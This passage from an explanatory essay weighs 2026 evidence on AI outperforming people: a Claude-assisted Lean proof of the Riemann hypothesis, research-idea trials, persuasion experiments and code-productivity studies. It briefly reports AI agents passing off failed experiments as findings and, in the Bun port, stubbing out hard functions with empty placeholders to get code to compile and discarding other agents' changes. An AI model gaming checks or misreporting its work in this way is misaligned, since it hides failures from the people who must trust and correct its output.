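The proof still lacked a complete explanation that a person could read. Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with AI tools from three companies, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code establishes the theorem without the guide.

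The best-known figure about the proof is wrong. Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the number. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, said the length had surprised him more than the claim itself. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge then explained that the figure was a joke and apologized for the confusion. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long to read.

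On 4 December, after the joke had been corrected, a picture caption in Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still described the solution as "17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages". Printing the code at 68 lines a page would take 250,000 pages, but Alpöge had been talking about the written version.

Alpöge also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might prove unnecessary. Sernau's version, published within days, confirmed that much of it was. The code's length, 17 million lines, is therefore not a reliable measure of how deep or difficult the proof is.

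The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published a paper in December 2026, the institute could not have paid before the end of 2028. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and discussions were continuing.

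### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Two reports on the proof credit different parties, and neither matches Alpöge's own account. The Lean and Mathlib communities call it "Alpöge's proof" and never mention Claude, while the Hindustan Times headline says that AI conquered the problem.

Alpöge, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that he had Claude working on combining two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He then "guided us to the right situation" in the real problem, where Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So his contribution was judging where to look, and Claude did most of the technical work that followed, in areas where he was not an expert.

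Reports disagree about who thought of the chain of theta lifts. Maier says Alpöge credits it to Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out its length. The note says ideas from the simplified version "led us" to examine such chains, and credits Claude only with the length, √X. The chain was probably a joint idea, and the length is the clearest single contribution that Alpöge attributes to Claude.

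The note includes a timeline, which Claude compiled:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | A determinant related to Stepanov's method, which thezvi attributes to OpenAI's release that day |
| 19 October onward | Work on a formula from the simpler setting, in which the signs of the terms prevent them from canceling |
| 20 October | A definite switch to a weighted count of primes |
| 16 November | Proof of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions |

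The steps cover 41 days, but the whole effort took longer. Alpöge had been learning tools for this problem since he was a student, and the starting point may have come from a competitor's model. A mathematician without his preparation might not have recognized that starting point as useful.

Alpöge also has a conflict of interest. He works for Anthropic, which gains when Claude gets the credit, and Maier notes that the announcement came a day after the company's stock market debut. Alpöge called the cynical view of the timing false. But a mathematician who has just proved the Riemann hypothesis has a strong reason to keep the credit for himself, which makes it more believable when he gives some to Claude. He also concedes that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

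The division of labor is better documented for the August work. Anthropic published the transcripts, and the first version of Claude's paper attributes the argument and its verification to the model. Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it, so people remain answerable for mistakes.

### Masullo's draft without AI

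Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a separate draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it for months. They had planned to spend another year on it, but decided to release it when the news broke.

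Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reproduces part of a New York Times report, says that he avoided AI partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas, since a model might later produce a proof without crediting him. Other mathematicians may well share this worry after the September dispute over Codex and the Navier–Stokes prompts.

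Conrad told the newspaper that the proof was credible and had no major gaps. Masullo said that the paper was not fit for submission, and the text supports his caution. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, in Rzeczpospolita, reports that page 522 of the 940-page manuscript contains a note reminding him to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. About eight hours after publishing the manuscript, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy was correct.

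This draft is still unverified. If it can be repaired, it would show that one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and possibly a more general result, since Masullo aimed at a larger family of functions than Alpöge did. That would weaken any claim that the problem was beyond human ability, but it would not reduce Claude's contribution to the existing proof.

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Alpöge did leave others to explain it, at least at first, and Tao's remarks on digesting proofs are about that burden. But unlike most of OpenAI's October papers, this proof didn't require anyone to check for errors by hand.

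### What the proof shows about intelligence

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". On this view, the proof is evidence of what an expert can do with AI, and much weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Alpöge's account supports this view, because a person who knew the field chose the direction.

The best reply is that Claude had needed far less steering in August, when the person prompting it was a non-mathematician who mostly encouraged it. It found the new bound without anyone suggesting that target. But the August problem was much easier, so the two results together suggest that skilled guidance still matters for the hardest problems. Giving the same model to several mathematicians with different backgrounds would show how much such guidance matters. If only a specialist like Alpöge could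 get a proof from it, Strogatz's view would hold beyond this case.

Another objection is that nobody knows *why* the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that convincing people of a theorem used to require explaining it, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Lean can check a proof without anyone following it. Mathematicians now know that their most famous conjecture is true, but they still lack the explanation that many of them have wanted for 167 years.

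This is a loss compared with a well-written proof, but it may be temporary. The code contains every step, and the first people to study it shortened it to a fraction of its length in five days. The loss also reflects what people understand so far, and doesn't show that the model lacked insight. If a mathematician left a correct proof in a language nobody else could read, people would not conclude that the mathematician was unintelligent.

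De Toffoli and Duede go further and dispute that it is a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have served their purpose because people can understand and share them. A mathematician who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, whereas someone who accepts 17 million unread lines seems to be trusting an authority.

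But anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers, including several that other people wrote independently. This requires trusting software, but takes less trust in individuals than accepting a long paper because two referees approved it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on one another's work outside their specialties, and that written proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. They make a good case that an intelligible proof is more valuable, but it seems clearer to say that the theorem has a proof and still lacks an explanation than to avoid the word "proof".

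A separate question is whether the result contains an idea, meaning something that one person can tell another and that the other can use elsewhere. The 17 million lines as a whole don't meet this standard, but parts of the argument may. "Make the chain √X long" fits in one sentence, and Alpöge gave it as one of tens of examples of how Claude had amazed him. Until specialists have worked through the argument, his enthusiasm is the main evidence for its importance. The August argument is firmer evidence that Claude can have ideas, because outside experts could read it and Maynard found something new in it.

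Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of AI safety, calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This answers the suspicion that AI companies only solve famous problems that happen to suit machines. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself, and this worries him more than the mathematics does. He compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not yet usable in a weapon but shows that the process works.

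Understanding AI replies that the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still have trouble planning a wedding. Lean can reliably check whether a proof works, but no comparable test exists for a wedding plan, a business strategy or a promising research question. Yudkowsky's argument partly allows for this, since it covers only what can be tested. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of AI research has clear tests. The proof can't settle that question, and Musk's post claiming that superintelligence had arrived didn't address it.

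The proof is strong but narrow evidence that AI can surpass people. The whole field of number theory had failed to solve the problem since 1859. However, a mathematician working with a model found the proof, so the result doesn't show that the model alone is better than the field.

### The forecasts it overturned

Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. These predictions come from thezvi and Understanding AI:

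| Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | A proof in about 2035, according to its estimate just before the announcement |
| Terence Tao, 35 days before | "Maybe 2050", and with something beyond current AI |
| Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) | 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would fall by the end of 2026 |
| Claude | 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window |

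These forecasts were wrong to different degrees. The superforecasters' estimate of 10 percent could have been reasonable, since events with that probability happen one time in ten. Claude's figure implied a 1 in 2,000 chance, and it wrote that anything above 0.5 percent would be "badly miscalibrated". Claude later acknowledged that it should have considered why someone was asking. The Metaculus date had moved earlier since July, when it was in the 2040s, but thezvi notes that many forecasters there don't update their numbers continuously, so the published date was probably later than they really expected.

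Matt Schwartz, who expected rapid progress, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. The bet was at even odds, which favored Litt because most people thought a proof by then very unlikely. thezvi points out that Litt could easily have hedged the bet, and that Litt almost won even though AI progressed much faster than expected.

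Another famous problem, P versus NP, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week of the announcement, the price on real-money prediction markets for a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent. thezvi calls this an overreaction, although he also thinks 5 percent was too low. The Riemann proof is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that AI won't solve a problem for decades, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a promising approach to P versus NP.

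## Research ideas and arguments judged against human experts

No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing in the way that Lean can check a proof. To compare AI with people at producing ideas and arguments, researchers have to ask experts for their opinion, try the ideas out, or measure how an argument affects its audience. Experts' opinions of ideas have differed from the results of trying the same ideas out.

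### Proposals from a model and from 49 researchers

The best-known comparison is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each had ten days to write one proposal for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. All the proposals covered new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics. A program removed near-duplicates, and the model expanded the rest and ranked them in a tournament.

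Another model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell which rewritten proposals came from AI were right half the time, no better than guessing. 79 researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They also scored a second set of AI proposals, which Si, rather than the model, had picked.

| Average score | Human | AI, picked by the model | AI, picked by Si |
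|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI's lead in novelty held up under three statistical tests, while the differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance. The lead was modest at 0.8 points, since individual scores typically differed from their average by about 1.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of an AI proposal would give a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human one about 62 percent of the time.

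The experts in the comparison group didn't submit their best ideas. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked their submitted ideas in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The AI's proposals were also selected from thousands, while each person submitted only one. The comparison is fair for deciding where to get a good proposal, but it doesn't show how good the model's typical idea is.

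Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and tested how well one half's scores predicted which proposals the other half would rank near the top or bottom. The accuracy was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At two large AI conferences, where reviewers see finished papers, the same measure gave 66 and 72 percent. Averaging hundreds of reviews can still show a difference between two groups, but a single proposal's score is unreliable.

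### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 of the proposals, 24 written by AI and 19 by people. They assigned each proposal at random to a researcher who didn't know its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours building the method, testing it and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, scored the results.

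| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead on all four, but with only 43 projects this could be chance. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human lead is statistically significant on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the safer conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their advantage, while the human ideas weren't shown to be better.

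Reviewers of the proposals had mostly assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method beat a simpler one, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly any proposal reviewers had mentioned.

Other explanations account for little of the drop. Six AI proposals called for tests with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic scoring. Leaving out those six doesn't change the result. The researchers also spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113 on human ideas), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

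On most measures, a proposal's score before the trial was only weakly related to its score afterward. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting once they were carried out. Experts who read a proposal are largely judging how promising it sounds, and in 2024 a model could already write proposals that sounded more promising than those of working researchers. That model is long out of date, so the scores don't show how good current models' ideas are, but untested ideas are hard to judge whichever model wrote them.

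### Proposals that reuse published work

A novelty score also depends on whether the reviewer knows the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents had copied something and to look for the source. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' program, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

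The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches an existing one step by step). When they gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors whether they agreed. The authors agreed in 12 cases, or 24 percent of the 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm another six cases because they could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

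One of Si and colleagues' own examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", scored a 5. It matched a 2023 paper part by part but used different names. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" was the proposal's "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study did not notice the overlap.

The program that wrote the proposals searched for similar papers and discarded any proposal that was too close to one, but this removed only about 1 percent of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks on proposals that a model had deliberately copied from existing papers. Given both texts, two models recognized about 89 percent of the copies. When they had to find the source through a search engine, one model caught 51 percent and the other 69 percent.

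The study has no human comparison group, so the 24 percent doesn't show that the model copies more than people do. People also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, and nobody searched the 49 researchers' proposals with the same suspicion. The instructions may also have biased the experts, and source authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points. Still, the study shows that some of the novelty that reviewers saw in 2024 wasn't there.

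### Why a thousand ideas may be far fewer

Models can produce ideas quickly, but they repeat themselves. Si and colleagues had Claude write 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were clearly different from one another, even though the researchers gave it the titles of earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them. Gupta and Pruthi ran the same program with 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones, so writing eight times as many ideas yielded only about 45 percent more distinct ones.

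A small example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a model can produce 200 ideas on a topic. Ten of them make up 60 percent of its answers, and the other 190 share the remaining 40 percent equally.

| Ideas written | Distinct ideas (expected) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46 |
| 500 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 177 |
| 4,000 | 200 |

An agent working at 41 tokens a second, the speed of the Navier–Stokes agents, could write 1,000 proposals of typical length in about 11 hours. If 177 of them are distinct and 24 percent of those reuse published work, about 135 remain. A person would need about seven working years to try each one for 103 hours, so nearly all the time would go into finding out which ideas are good.

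A model can't reliably shorten the list either. The best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tested agreed with the human reviewers 53 percent of the time, slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites more recent work in which models reviewing papers gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts.

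Using several models would help only if their ideas differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

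These numbers overstate how similar the ideas are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when the ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

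Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried, so the example exaggerates the problem. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety.

Neither study collected answers from people, who might also think of a river first. Gupta and Pruthi did make a limited comparison with human work, and found that the titles of AI proposals on a topic were about three quarters as spread out as the titles of human papers. Titles show only the general direction of a project, but this suggests that the model explored a narrower range than the research community as a whole. A single researcher might explore an even narrower range than the model.

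### Whole projects judged by the original authors

The seven working years in the example would matter much less if agents could try the ideas themselves. AI companies say their models already do a growing share of their research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can handle a whole project. It took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for using the model, additional money for processors, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

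The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these directions on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded mainly by adding caveats to the existing findings.

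Coming up with a new idea was again less of a problem than carrying it out. One of the papers got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best score, but 2 for quality and 1 for clarity.

Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may be harsher, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach. The authors were also an unusually demanding comparison group, since few people knew more about those two questions. The six-day limit doesn't explain the failure, because both agents finished early and spent less than half the money allotted for the model.

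Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias but is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same mistakes, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. But GPT-6 Astra far outscored Sol on ARC-AGI-3 only about two months after Sol's test. The projects' results are good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but may not hold for later ones.

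### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September, Anthropic claimed that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed, in viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. People wrote the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work.

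The company says an expert would have needed weeks or even months for the search. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 agent-hours, while an expert works roughly 500 hours in three months. By this estimate, an agent needed about 40 hours to do what the expert would do in one, so the speed came from the number of agents, as it mostly did for Navier–Stokes.

Four days after the announcement, a University of Copenhagen scientist disputed how independent the discovery was. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work.

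If the team's account is right, Claude was not the first to notice the system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic said the enzyme was already known and claimed only that Claude "appeared to be" the first to recognize key features of the system around it. This could have been an honest mistake, since a literature search would not have found an unpublished discovery.

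It is harder to tell whether Claude learned of the system from the Copenhagen group. Research shared with a chatbot doesn't necessarily enter the training data, and matching findings don't prove copying, because both teams could have seen the same pattern in the same kind of data. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes independent discovery more plausible. As with Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, only the company has the records that could settle the question.

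Two days after the New York Times story, Bassi (2026) still wrote in the Smithsonian magazine article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". Even by Anthropic's account, people did a considerable share of the work, since they chose the kind of search and tested the result.

It is also uncertain how important the discovery is. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way of editing genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeated DNA "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released. His comment is an expert's opinion of an idea that is still largely untested, and such opinions were a poor guide in Si and colleagues' trial.

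### Persuasion against debate champions and canvassers

The effect of an argument on an audience is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

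The human side was strong. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human group | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
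|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI's results in that experiment alone. The AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching, measured the same way. During about eight hours of coaching, the debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

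None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. This is strong evidence that the AI is better than people at one narrow task, changing strangers' opinions in a short text conversation.

The canvassers then tried to raise money for Save the Children, for which their firm had collected donations for seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. The three-to-one ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving up part of a bonus is also a different decision from donating one's own money on the street.

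### Speed, facts and quality of argument

The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

When limited to human speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after coaching. Its advantage over them came from how much it could write in the time available.

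The extra text consisted largely of factual statements that could be checked. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. This is only a correlation. The experiment also restricted speed and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

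The rules may also have slowed people down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a folder of ready-made arguments might do better than the debaters.

An automated fact-checker rated some models as more accurate than the human groups and others as far less accurate. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicions that their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Winning such a contest is therefore weak evidence that a person or an AI had the better case.

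The experiments also don't show that AI is more persuasive in general. The paper's June title was about AI out-persuading expert humans, and the revised title adds "in text-based dialogue". Canvassers and politicians often speak face to face, where a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say and the listener could interrupt.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months, when participants received a new bonus. This fading matters less to a charity, which keeps the money it has already collected, than to a political campaign, which may have to persuade the same people again before the election.

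## Software: fast code and slower delivery

Code is easier to check than a research idea because a computer can test it. Programming has therefore produced some of the clearest cases of AI working far faster than people. Programmers also keep detailed records of what happens after someone writes the code, and these show much smaller gains.

### The port of Bun

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who three months later encouraged Claude in the work that led to its result on the Riemann zeros, had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and it had 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers manage the computer's memory themselves in Zig, and mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, rejects many of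 these mistakes.

According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. It went roughly like this:

1. Sumner discussed with Claude for about three hours how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide.
2. He tried the process on three files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.
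3. Up to 64 copies did the same for all 1,448 files, writing as many as 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked yet.
4. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives 1,600, which has probably lost a zero.)
5. They worked through the failures in Bun's own tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

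Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would make the port roughly 33 times as fast. He works for Anthropic, but the estimate doesn't look inflated, because each engineer would have had to translate and debug more than 700 lines every working day. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, probably less than three such engineers earn in a year. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of only about 11 a second each if all 64 ran throughout, so most of the speed again came from parallel work.

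The job suited AI unusually well. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what to build. The work divided naturally into files. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. They were also more thorough than most programs' tests, making almost 1.4 million individual checks on one system.

It also needed an engineer who knew the program well. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work by using commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when told to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

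### What happened after the eleven days

The new version passed every test but didn't behave exactly like the old one. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" runs the code inside it in every version of a program, but the Rust command that Claude used drops that code from the version users receive. As a result, one function worked for developers but silently disappeared for users.

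The team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new Bun on 17 June, about six weeks after the port began. On 19 July, Willison noted that the new Bun was still available only in a preview channel called canary. A regular release would therefore take at least 11 weeks from the start of the port, rather than 11 days.

This is still very fast compared with a year. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs, and it runs 2 to 5 percent faster than the original. The port is strong evidence of superhuman speed at translating a well-tested program. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI can build new software, because most programming doesn't start with a finished program to copy.

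### Twice as many changes at one company

Ordinary development depends more on people reading each other's code. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

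Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

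The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 percent in newer parts of the company's code and 12 percent in the oldest parts, where it could be due to chance. He and his colleagues connect this with an earlier field study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent on mature open-source projects.

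Review didn't keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the percentage fell. The number rose from 39 (39 percent of 100) to about 65 (21 percent of 310). The number that no person reviewed grew much faster, from about 11 to about 99.

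He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and programmers weren't more likely to open a bug fix shortly after an AI-written change. Both measures are coarse and wouldn't reveal a flaw that makes the program harder to modify in two years. The study also ended before such flaws could have much effect.

He and colleagues consider the company a near-ideal setting and its results closer to an upper bound than an average. Review has also become less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor,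 so a small number of very active contributors probably cause it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent.

### From written code to released software

A merged pull request is still not something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work independently:

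| Measure | Output after adopting AI tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The most quoted figure, a 180 percent increase in coding activity, counts commits. People can cite the first row of the same study's results to impress investors or the last to justify skepticism. MIT Sloan quotes a professor who hears that programmers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That may well be true of writing code, but releases increased by only 30 percent.

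Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the additional apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which.

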